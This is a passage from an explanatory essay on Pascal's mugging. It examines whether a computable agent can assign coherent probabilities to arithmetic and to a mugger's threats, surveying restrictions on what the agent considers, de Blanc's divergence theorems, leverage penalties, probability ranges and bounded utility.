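If an algorithm computed coherent probabilities for this language and gave the law a probability above 0, we could also compute the probability of any statement given the law, by dividing one probability by another. These conditional probabilities would be both computable and coherent relative to the theory with the law added, which is impossible. So every computable coherent assignment gives probability 0 to a simple law that physicists discovered centuries ago, and no number of photographs can raise that probability.

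### Only statements that the axioms settle

An agent that keeps all of arithmetic could refuse to consider any statement that Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes. If somebody guaranteed that the mugger would never make such a statement, the agent could compute every probability it needed by searching for a proof or a refutation.

But the agent can't enforce this rule itself, because no algorithm can recognise which statements are settled. It couldn't give 1/2 to every unsettled statement for the same reason. If the mugger says "Q halts", where Q is the program that searches Peano arithmetic for a contradiction, the agent will search forever without finding out that the statement broke the rule.

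The agent could try to narrow the gap by also accepting statements that other theories settle, such as Peano arithmetic with various added axioms. *Pour-El's Landscape* describes Mostowski's 1961 theorem that for any sequence of consistent extensions of R that an algorithm can generate, even an infinite one, some single statement is independent of every theory in the sequence.

A more practical rule requires the mugger to supply a proof or a refutation with each statement. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the agent can easily tell which statements qualify. But the mugger can't prove from the axioms of arithmetic that he has prisoners, or anything else about the world. If the rule applies to every statement, it therefore excludes all such claims, including the threat. If it applies only to mathematical statements, the mugger can prove that 3^^^^3 is a number and then make the same threat.

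### Only computations with a time limit

We can settle whether program q halts within a million steps by running it for that long, but it may be impossible to settle whether q ever halts. The agent could therefore accept a claim about a computation only if the claim includes a time limit.

The same idea works for arithmetic in general if each "for every" and "there is" has a stated upper bound. The agent may then consider whether Goldbach's conjecture holds for all even numbers up to 10^100, but not whether it always holds. Mercier and colleagues consider this restriction as a way to save Gaifman and Snir's system. They find that arithmetic can define probabilities for somewhat larger fragments of its language, but an algorithm can compute them only for the bounded fragment. They call the restriction "draconian" and don't regard it as a serious option.

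An agent can easily check whether a statement has the required bounds. Every statement that does is provable or refutable, so its only coherent probability is 0 or 1, but the agent may need to do the whole calculation to find out which. For example, the restriction allows statements about the digit of pi in position 10^100, and assigning a probability of 1/10 to each possible digit is still incoherent. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues wanted to handle claims about computations that are too large to run, so this restriction does not solve their problem.

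In general, an agent can't accurately predict whether a program will halt within a time limit much faster than by running it. Suppose an agent answers every question of the form "does this program halt within two million steps?" in at most a million steps. We can write a program that runs the agent's procedure on this question about the program itself, then loops forever if the answer is a probability of 1/2 or more and halts otherwise. Running the procedure takes little more than a million steps, so if the program halts, it does so within two million. The agent's probability is therefore off by at least 1/2, on a question it could have settled by running the program for two million steps.

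Even if statements can use only addition, the computation can take too long. For some statements of n symbols, every algorithm takes at least about 2^(2^(cn)) steps, where c is a positive constant. If c were 1/10, a statement of 100 symbols could require 2^1,024 steps, a number with 309 digits.

Time limits don't hinder the mugger much. A short program computes 3^^^^3 and then halts, so he can use that number in his threat. He can also claim that a program will not halt within 3^^^^3 steps. For a five-state Turing machine, this limit has the same effect as no limit, because it is far above the busy beaver value BB(5).

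### Only short statements

Suppose the agent's language has 20 symbols and the agent accepts only statements of up to 100 symbols. There are about 10^130 strings of up to that length, so a finite table could list a coherent probability for every statement among them. Some program prints that table, since a program can contain any finite text, but the difficulty is finding the right program, as with the halting problem.

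No single algorithm can produce a coherent table of probabilities for every length limit. If one could, we could take any statement, produce the table for its length, and look the statement up. Every theorem would have probability 1 and every refutable statement 0, so we could tell the two apart, which no algorithm can do. This is true even if the tables for different lengths disagree about independent statements.

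In *Forbidden Information*, the computer scientist Leonid Levin considers a universal list of yes-or-no questions, some of which have no prescribed answer, and a table that answers every n-bit question and gets all the prescribed ones right. He measures the information that two texts share by the number of bits we save when we describe them together instead of separately, so two copies of the same random million-bit file share about a million bits. He proves that a table for n-bit questions shares almost n bits with the opening digits of a number like Omega. A program that prints the table must therefore be at least about n bits long, so an agent that wants to allow longer statements needs a longer program.

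Tossing coins doesn't get around this. Levin mentions an artificial theory that has no computable completion but comes with a list of pairs of axioms. Choosing one axiom from each pair at random gives a completion with probability 99%. This can't be done for Peano arithmetic, because random choices don't provide information about a particular number such as Omega. *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014) explains that Levin wanted to show that no physical process could produce a completion of Peano arithmetic. This requires a further assumption, plausible but not a theorem, that no physical process can increase the information we have about a specific mathematical sequence.

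Levin credits Laurent Bienvenu with the observation that, for some tables, someone who has the table still needs about n more bits to write down the digits of Omega. To extract them, they would also have to know the length of the shortest program that prints the table.

People can build such tables by hand if the length limit is small enough. Calude, Dinneen and Shu did something similar when they worked out which programs of up to 84 bits halt on their machine. But a length limit does little to protect the agent from a mugger who can describe an enormous number briefly. The agent also has to fix its vocabulary in advance. Otherwise the mugger can define a one-letter name for a program of any length and then make a short statement about it.

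### Only sentences about observations

Gaifman and Snir's own solution was to require definable probabilities only for simple empirical sentences, such as "it rains on day 3 and not on day 7". These sentences can combine particular facts with "and", "or" and "not", but they can't include "every day" or "some day".

Coherent probabilities are easy to compute for sentences without quantifiers such as "every" or "some". If the agent treats each day's weather as a fair coin flip, "it rains on day 1 and on day 2" gets 1/4. Gaifman and Snir proved that these simple probabilities determine the probability of every other sentence in the language, but that doesn't mean an algorithm can compute it. The sentence "program q halts after some number of steps n, and it rains on day n" has probability 1/2 if q halts and 0 if it doesn't, so an algorithm that computed the probabilities of all such sentences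 would solve the halting problem.

Mercier and colleagues object that this solution removes the reason for including arithmetic, since the only arithmetic in the simple sentences is the numbers that label the days. Galileo's law, for instance, doesn't qualify as a simple sentence because it is about all the marks on the ruler. The agent can only consider finite parts of it, such as the ball appearing at marks 4 and 9.

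The objection is good if the agent wants to know whether a law is true, but weaker if the agent only wants to predict what happens next. The probability of rain tomorrow given the past week's weather is a ratio of two simple probabilities, so an algorithm that computes both can compute the ratio if the denominator isn't 0. Solomonoff's prior also gives probabilities to strings of observations rather than to laws.

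The limit allows the ordinary threat because Gaifman and Snir count any added predicate as empirical, whether or not anyone can observe what it describes. "The mugger kills his prisoners on day 1" has the same form as "it rains on day 1". A stricter rule could exclude events outside the Matrix because the agent will never see them, but this would restrict subject matter, which computability doesn't require.

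### Nothing about the agent's own probabilities

The diagonal program runs the agent's own procedure, and the sentence that no probability fits is about the probability the agent assigns to it. One apparent solution is therefore to ban statements about the agent's probabilities and keep the rest of arithmetic.

Such a ban is easy to evade, because a computable agent is a program, and arithmetic can describe any program. If the agent's program has the code number 817 and the ban covers every statement in which 817 appears, the mugger can write 816 + 1 instead. Every banned statement has a permitted equivalent. An algorithm that computed coherent probabilities for the permitted statements would therefore let us compute them for all of arithmetic, which no algorithm can do.

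To ban every description of its procedure, however the mugger writes it, the agent would have to recognise any program that always gives the same answers as its own. Take any program q, and write a new program that responds to a statement of n symbols by running q for n steps. If q hasn't halted by then, the new program outputs the agent's probability for the statement, and if q has halted, it outputs 2, which is not a probability. The new program matches the agent's on every statement if and only if q never halts, so recognising all such programs would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

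Some agents don't need the ban, because the mugger can't describe their probabilities in arithmetic anyway. For example, arithmetic can't define the assignment that gives 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood. But no algorithm can compute that assignment either. Arithmetic can describe any probabilities that an algorithm computes. Yuan regards this as an advantage for logical inductors, because it allows them to reason about themselves.

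The ban wouldn't protect an agent from the ordinary threat anyway, because the mugger's threat to kill 3^^^^3 people isn't about the agent's probabilities.

### Only claims with a deadline

The last restriction is to consider only claims that someone will check by a set date. Suppose a referee fills in a form with 20 yes-or-no boxes at noon on Friday. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible forms. The agent can give them any nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The probability of a claim is the total weight of the forms that make it true. These probabilities are coherent and easy to compute, although the number of forms doubles with each extra box.

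The agent can also consider mathematical questions if the boxes are about what people will have discovered. It might give probability 0.05 to "someone has published a proof of Goldbach's conjecture by Friday", 0.01 to "someone has published a counterexample by Friday", and 0.94 to neither. This is coherent even if Peano arithmetic settles the conjecture, because its axioms don't determine what people will publish. But it doesn't give the agent a probability that the conjecture is true. If the referee is instead a known program with a fixed number of steps, its verdict is a bounded computation, and the only coherent probability is again 0 or 1.

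The deadline must be part of the claim. The agent can tell from the wording that "someone has published a proof by Friday" has a deadline, but it may not know before Friday whether anyone will settle the conjecture itself by then.

A deadline doesn't rule out self-reference. The referee can easily check the claim "the agent's price for this claim at noon is below 50 cents", so the bookmaker can profit from it just as he did from G.

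Deadlines exclude the mugger's ordinary threat, since no referee in our world can count deaths outside the Matrix. The mugger can meet the deadline only by threatening people the referee can count, and there are far fewer than 3^^^^3 of them. But the rule also stops the agent from assigning a probability to anything that happens after the deadline or where the referee can't observe it, such as a leak from a nuclear waste store 10,000 years from now.

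The verdicts on all these restrictions are:

| What the agent will consider | Can an algorithm compute coherent probabilities? | Can the agent recognise what qualifies? | Does the ordinary threat qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition without multiplication, plus K | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Statements that the axioms settle | Yes, if nothing else gets in | Only if a proof or refutation comes with the statement | Only if the rule exempts claims about the world |
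| Computations with a time limit | Yes, but the cost may be far too high | Yes | Yes |
| Statements up to a fixed length | Yes for each length, but no method works for every length | Yes, if the vocabulary is fixed | Yes |
| Simple sentences about observations | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the events must be visible to the agent |
| Anything except the agent's own probabilities | No | Only if the ban is on particular wordings, which the mugger can avoid | Yes |
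| Claims that a referee will check by a set date | Yes, for a finite list of possible reports | Yes, if the deadline is part of the claim | No, if the deaths happen where nobody can check |

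## Does any of this answer Pascal's mugging?

The claim that no probability covers everything the mugger might say comes from *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay by Gwern. The essay responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the story, in which the mugger, before making an offer, asks the agent for the probability that the mugger would keep his side of a deal. The agent answers one in a quadrillion. The mugger then asks for $20 now in return for $100 quadrillion tomorrow, and the agent calculates that accepting has an expected gain of $100 − $20 = $80.

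Gwern objects to naming a probability in advance because it would have to cover whatever the mugger says next, including claims about halting programs and digits of Omega. Gwern concludes that giving any probability is impossible.

The probability that the mugger's next statement is true is an average over the statements he might make, weighted by how likely he is to make each one. If the agent thinks there is a 0.1% chance that he will say anything about Omega or halting programs, the probabilities of those statements can't change the average by more than 0.001.

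The essay is also wrong to suggest that if each of infinitely many possible offers has a positive probability, the total can only be 1 or infinity. For example, 1/200 + 1/400 + 1/800 + … is 1/100. The offers don't need to have the same positive probability, which would be impossible for infinitely many offers, just as it is for the numbers in de Finetti's lottery.

### The case for an undefined sum

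A gap that hardly affects a probability can greatly change an expected utility, and this gives the critic of the mugging a better argument. The expected utility of paying is a sum over everything that might be true, whether or not the mugger mentions it. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2^1,000 to living in a world where paying would kill 3^^^^3 people if a certain program q never halts, but has no usable probability for "q never halts". The expected number of deaths from this possibility could then be anything from 0 to 3^^^^3/2^1,000, and dividing 3^^^^3 by 2^1,000 makes hardly any difference to it.

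The critic can argue that a sum containing such a term has no value and so can't be compared with five dollars. The mugger's calculation then fails even if his threat has nothing to do with q.

But every coherent assignment for arithmetic gives this term a definite value, so the critic still has to assume that a rational agent can use only probabilities it can compute.

### The ordinary threat

The theorems about arithmetic don't bear on whether Yudkowsky's mugger is lying. We can add K, the statement that he will kill his prisoners if refused, to all of arithmetic just as we added it to the theory of addition. If P is a coherent assignment for arithmetic and p is a number from 0 to 1, we can give "A and K" probability P(A) × p for every arithmetical statement A. The enlarged assignment is coherent for every choice of p. An agent can therefore be badly wrong about Omega and still assign K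 a sensible probability.

Many of the troublesome terms also cancel, because the agent only has to compare paying with refusing. If 3^^^^3 people will die if q never halts, whether or not the agent pays, the agent can ignore q. The term above doesn't cancel this way, because in it q matters only if the agent pays. But there is an equally simple possibility in which q matters only if the agent refuses. If the term above leaves the expected utility of paying undefined, this possibility does the same for refusing.

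The agent still has to either pay or keep its money. When Gwern proposed an early form of the argument on LessWrong in 2010, one commenter objected that it would count against making any decision, so it couldn't be a reason for this one. An agent that kept its money because the expected utility of paying was undefined would have the same reason not to buy lunch. The commenter added that an agent that can't work out what to do falls back on some default, and asked where that default comes from.

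So if the critic is right, the agent has no expected-utility argument for paying or for refusing, because expected utility no longer ranks the two. The agent needs some other rule to choose between them.

### A hundred times the offer

In 2010, Gwern treated muggers as Turing machines, each rewritten to halt if it would deliver on the deal and run forever if it would cheat. The fraction of muggers who deliver is then a halting probability like Omega, and no algorithm can compute it.

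Another commenter replied that a decision often doesn't require the exact probability. Even if no algorithm computes p, the agent may be able to establish that p is below 0.1, which may be enough to decide. Gwern answered with the case of an agent who works out that p is at most 0.01. The mugger then multiplies his offer by 100, and because the agent can't rule out that p is exactly 0.01, the mugger gets his money.

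Suppose the mugger wants $20 and the agent's upper bound on p is 0.01. If he offers $1,000 in return, the offer is worth at most $10, so the agent should refuse. If he raises it to $100,000, the offer is worth at most $1,000, and the bound no longer justifies refusing. But it doesn't justify paying either, because p could be far below the bound. If p is 0.0001, the new offer is worth only $10. To justify paying, the agent would have to establish that p is above 0.0002.

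If p were like Omega, though, what the agent could learn would favour the mugger. Running programs can only raise the lower bound on such a number, so the agent would eventually find out if the offer were worth more than $20, but might never find out if it were worth less.

The example doesn't depend on p being uncomputable. If the agent had calculated that p was exactly 0.01 and kept to that figure, the larger offer would be worth $1,000 and the agent would pay. It is vulnerable because its probability stays the same while the offer grows. The other commenter pointed this out, citing the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that larger claims deserve lower probabilities.

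### Utilities that outrun any prior

An expected utility can also lack a value when no probability is missing. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, models the environment as a function that takes a number from the agent and returns another number. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one. Its utility depends on the number that comes back. The theorem has three conditions:

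1. The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits what it has seen so far, and each has a positive probability.
2. Some algorithm assigns each program a positive number that is no greater than the probability of the corresponding hypothesis. For the nth program, it might be 1/2^n.
3. The size of the utility, ignoring its sign, is always at least that of some computable function that has no upper limit.

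Under these conditions, the sum defining the expected utility of the new input doesn't converge. The second condition doesn't require the probabilities themselves to be computable, so the theorem covers priors like Solomonoff's.

The proof uses a relative of the busy beaver function. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs produces on the new input, ignoring programs that never halt. We can turn the program that produces B(n) into a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has seen and then returns a result whose utility has an absolute value of at least B(n). By the second condition, this hypothesis has probability at least 1/f(n) for some computable function f. B(n) exceeds any computable function for infinitely many n, and whenever it exceeds f(n), the probability multiplied by the utility has an absolute value of at least 1. A series with infinitely many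 such terms can't converge.

A lottery shows how this can happen even with simple probabilities. Toss a coin until it lands heads, and let n be the number of tosses. Then choose one of the two-symbol Turing machines with n states at random, run it on a blank tape, and award one unit of utility for each step it takes if it halts. There are 64 such machines with one state, so each has probability 1/128. The longest-running machine that halts takes one step, so it adds about 0.008 to the expected utility. For two, three, four and five states, the longest-running machine adds about

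0.00007, 0.0000002, 0.0000000003, 0.00000002.

The sum diverges, although the terms so far suggest that it converges. There are about 2 × 10^17 machines with six states, and one of them is known to run for more steps than a tower of fifteen tens before it halts, so its term is astronomically large. The term for n states is greater than 1 for all large enough n, so the expected utility is infinite even though anyone can work out each machine's probability.

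Unbounded utility doesn't always cause this. Suppose an agent gets one unit of utility for each head before the first tail and is certain that the coin is fair. Its expected utility is 1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + …, which is 1. If the agent instead uses a prior like Solomonoff's, it also has to consider programs that print BB(n) heads and then a tail, and the sum diverges.

A second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), extends the result to an agent that interacts with its environment indefinitely. If the agent's utility has no upper limit, in a sense that an algorithm can exploit, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or plus infinity. If the utility has no lower limit either, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

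This comes closer to the critic's conclusion than anything about Omega does, but it gives the agent little reason to refuse the mugger. The agent's expected utilities were already undefined before the mugger spoke, and they are undefined for refusing as well as for paying.

The theorem also assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc calls this perhaps the paper's most questionable assumption. It is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families rather than about their families. The mugger's victims are outside the Matrix, where the agent will never perceive them, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover an agent that cares about them. De Blanc thinks a more general version may be possible.

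An agent that considers infinitely many threats like the mugger's can get an infinite or undefined sum even if each threat is finite. The EA Forum's topic page on the mugging still treats it as separate from the paradoxes of infinity, because the mugger himself never mentions an infinite utility.

Even then, the agent may be able to compare its options. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) assigns infinite numbers as expected values and distinguishes between larger and smaller ones. In the St Petersburg gamble, the player wins 2^n if a coin first lands heads on toss n. This happens with probability 1/2^n, so each n adds 1 to the expected value. In ordinary arithmetic, a 50% chance and a 25% chance of playing this game have the same infinite value. The paper's method gives the game the value log₂(ω), where ω is a particular infinite number, so a 50% chance is worth twice as much as a 25% chance.

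This weakens the step from "no finite expected utility" to "no reason to prefer either action". But the method adds up the contribution of each utility level in order, which requires the probability of each level, and an agent with a prior like Solomonoff's can't compute those probabilities.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

An agent could treat every probability below some threshold as 0. It would then need much less information, since an upper bound on p can show that p is below the threshold even if nobody can compute p. The mugger also gains nothing by naming a larger number.

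*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a game that exploits such an agent. Suppose it ignores probabilities of 1/20 or less. We roll a 20-sided die, pay the agent a penny for any result from 1 to 19, and take everything it owns if the result is 20. The agent ignores the 20, so it thinks it can only win. After 14 rolls, it has probably lost everything.

Each of the other faces also has a probability of 1/20. If the agent considers the faces one at a time, it ignores all 20, although one of them must come up. It expects to win only because it has grouped 19 of them together. *Pascal's Mugging*, on the EA Forum, raises the same objection to how risks are described. For example, a disaster with a one in a million chance of happening this century has roughly a one in 100 million chance this year. An agent with a threshold of one in 10 million would prepare for the disaster if it considered the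 risk over the century, but ignore it if it considered the risk over the year.

### Priors that shrink as the stakes grow

Hanson suggested that very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a huge number of others. If a mugger threatens 20 quadrillion people, the chance that the agent being mugged is the one who can save them might be about one in 20 quadrillion. *Pascal's Mugging* states the general rule as roughly a 1 in 10^n chance that someone has the power to affect 10^n people.

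Under this rule, the expected number of deaths is about 1 no matter how many people the mugger threatens. Adding arrows to the number doesn't strengthen his threat, but the agent still pays, because five dollars is very little to prevent one expected death. If the agent values a life at $10 million, the penalty would have to be two million times as severe before it could refuse.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that the probability an agent gives a promise should be inversely proportional to the promised reward. If the probability shrinks more slowly than that as the reward grows, the mugger can raise his offer until the agent accepts. If it shrinks faster, he can divide one large deal into many small ones that the agent will accept. Suppose the agent gives a promise of R dollars probability 100/R². It refuses to pay $20 for a promised $2 million, which it thinks is worth a small fraction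 of a cent. But it values a promised $1,000 at ten cents and will pay a penny for it. After 2,000 of these deals, it has paid $20 for promises totaling $2 million.

A proportional penalty doesn't avoid this, though Gwern claims it does. If the probability of receiving a promised R dollars is 1/R, every promise is worth a dollar, whatever its size. The agent still refuses to pay $20 for a promised $2 million, but will pay a penny 2,000 times for a promised $1,000 each time. Gwern's other defence, which is for the agent to trust the mugger less each time he breaks a promise, is better. If the agent halves the value of his promises each time, it can lose at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or two dollars.

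*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* also concedes that these penalties lead to strange beliefs. Fixing global warming might affect billions or trillions of future people, so an agent would have to start out almost certain that humanity can't do anything about it. *Pascal's Muggle*, a follow-up to Yudkowsky's original post, imagines a stranger who offers to save 10^(10^100) lives for five dollars. If the agent's prior for this is below 1/10^(10^100), it should apparently still think he is a fraud even after he snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears. If he then correctly calls a trillion coin tosses, the odds that he is telling the truth rise by a factor of about 10^(301 billion), which is still far too little to make the agent believe him. But the expected number of lives saved rises by about the same factor, so the agent should pay him while remaining practically certain that he is lying.

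The penalty would be less arbitrary if there were an independent reason for it. Yudkowsky observed in *Pascal's Mugging* that the usual versions of Occam's razor measure the length of a program but not the time or memory it uses. A prior that also penalised running time would make the threat extremely improbable, since simulating 3^^^^3 people takes at least 3^^^^3 steps. It would also make a very large universe improbable, for the same reason.

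De Blanc's theorem limits all these proposals. Suppose an agent's utility is computable and unbounded, and it wants a prior that gives every computable hypothesis a positive probability and every action a finite expected utility. If an algorithm could compute a positive probability for each program's hypothesis, the expected utilities would diverge. Any prior that meets both requirements must therefore include probabilities that no algorithm can compute, so the agent can't compute a penalty that is severe enough in every case. One reason is that it can't always work out how much is at stake. For example, the hypothesis might be that the number of deaths will equal the number of steps program q takes before it halts.

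### Only conditional probabilities

In *Pascal's Mugging Is Silly*, the statistician William Briggs thinks that the puzzle wrongly assumes the statement "the mugger will give me the money" has a probability by itself, when it only has a probability given some evidence. The mugger insists that this probability must be positive and raises his offer until the agent accepts. But if the agent's evidence is "this guy is a lunatic", Briggs deduces that the probability is 0, and larger promises only add to the evidence that the mugger is a lunatic.

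This explains why the agent doesn't have to accept a number that the mugger proposes. But a lunatic may be rich and may keep his word, so evidence that the mugger is a lunatic doesn't imply that the probability that he pays is exactly 0. If it is one in a trillion, the mugger can raise his offer again. To get 0, the agent has to add a premise that rules the payment out, and then nothing the mugger does will change its mind unless it gives up that premise.

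Conditional probabilities don't solve the problem with arithmetic either. No algorithm can compute coherent probabilities given the axioms of Peano arithmetic as evidence. Briggs also says that a tautology such as "the mugger might or might not pay" gives no information about Y. On his view, an agent may therefore lack a probability for some statements, but it still needs to know what to do about them.

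### Ranges of probabilities

An agent without a usable probability could use a range. Bradley, in a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, represents uncertain belief by a set of probability assignments and discusses rules for making decisions with such a set. Engineers have to design flood defences before they know how often floods will occur, and Bradley doubts that a single probability assignment is always the best way to represent what they know.

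Suppose the agent's range for p, the amount by which refusing raises the probability of the deaths, is 0 to 0.01. It should refuse if p is 0 and pay if p is 0.01, so the decision depends on its rule for handling the range. One cautious rule is to choose the action with the best worst case. The worst case for refusing is an expected 3^^^^3/100 extra deaths, and the worst case for paying is the loss of five dollars, so the agent gives in to the threat. With the same range, the rule would protect the agent if the mugger instead promised to create 3^^^^3 happy lives, because the worst case for paying would be losing five dollars and getting nothing in return.

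*Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) rejects probability ranges altogether. It quotes Peter Walley, who holds the opposing view that beliefs should be indeterminate when there is little evidence. Ranges can make an agent turn down free money. Suppose an agent's probability for "program P halts" ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, and we offer it two tickets at 40 cents each. One pays a dollar if P halts, and the other pays a dollar if P never halts. In the worst case, each ticket has an expected value of only ten cents, so a cautious agent that considers them one at a time refuses both, even though together they cost 80 cents and are certain to pay a dollar.

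*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses ranges to deal with a gap in Solomonoff's prior. Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing any more, and no algorithm can identify them all. The probabilities that the next bit is 0 and that it is 1 therefore add up to less than 1. The missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the sequence ends, which for an agent might mean its death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this interpretation and find it just as natural to treat the missing probability as complete ignorance.

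Suppose the next bit is 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, and the other half of the probability is missing. The agent gets 4 units of utility for a 0 and 10 for a 1. If the missing half means death, with a utility of 0, the expected utility is 1 + 2.5 = 3.5. If it means ignorance, we can divide it between 0 and 1 however we like, so the expected utility can be anything from 5.5 to 8.5. Wyeth and Hutter use a Choquet integral, which here gives the lowest of these values, 5.5. They find that this approach can be somewhat easier to compute than the one based on death.

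They also prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means that a long enough opening stretch of the agent's history determines the history's utility to any desired precision. In their setting, only finitely many actions and observations are possible at each step, so a continuous utility function must be bounded. If it were unbounded, we could choose each step so that utility remained unbounded over the possible continuations, and no opening stretch of the resulting history would determine its utility even roughly. The agent can therefore cope with missing probabilities here, but only with a bounded utility function, which prevents the mugger from raising the stakes indefinitely.

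### Bounded utility

De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the theorem and thinks bounding utility may be the simplest. The others are to consider fewer hypotheses, to make utility depend on something other than perceptions, or to use an uncomputable utility function. An example of the last is the length of the shortest program that produces everything the agent perceives, although it is hard to see why anyone would want to maximise that. This length has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that expected utilities can still be finite.

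A bound on utility also limits how much missing probabilities can affect expected utility. If utilities range from 0 to 1, and the possibilities that the agent can't assess have a total probability of at most 0.001, those possibilities can't change the expected utility of any action by more than 0.001. The same kind of limit applied to the weighted average of the mugger's possible statements.

Gwern's *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* considers a crude bound that treats anything worth more than $20 billion as worthless. An agent with this bound would prefer $19 billion to $21 billion. Gwern also worries that an immortal agent would eventually reach its maximum and have no reason to do anything else. Neither problem arises if utility levels off gradually. If n happy years have a utility of 1 − 1/2^n, another year is always an improvement, although the total never reaches 1.

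The drawback is that the agent has to care less about each additional person as the numbers grow. If a disaster has already killed enough people, the agent will hardly care whether another billion die. Many people find that unacceptable, since the later victims lose as much as the earlier ones did.

A bound doesn't guarantee that the agent will refuse, either. Suppose the worst possible outcome is as bad as the deaths of 10 billion people, and the agent values each life at $10 million. The mugger can then threaten a loss of at most 10^17 dollars. The agent should still pay him five dollars if refusing raises the probability of that outcome by more than one in 20 quadrillion. Possibilities that the agent can't assess could also make either paying or refusing the better choice if their total probability is larger than that.
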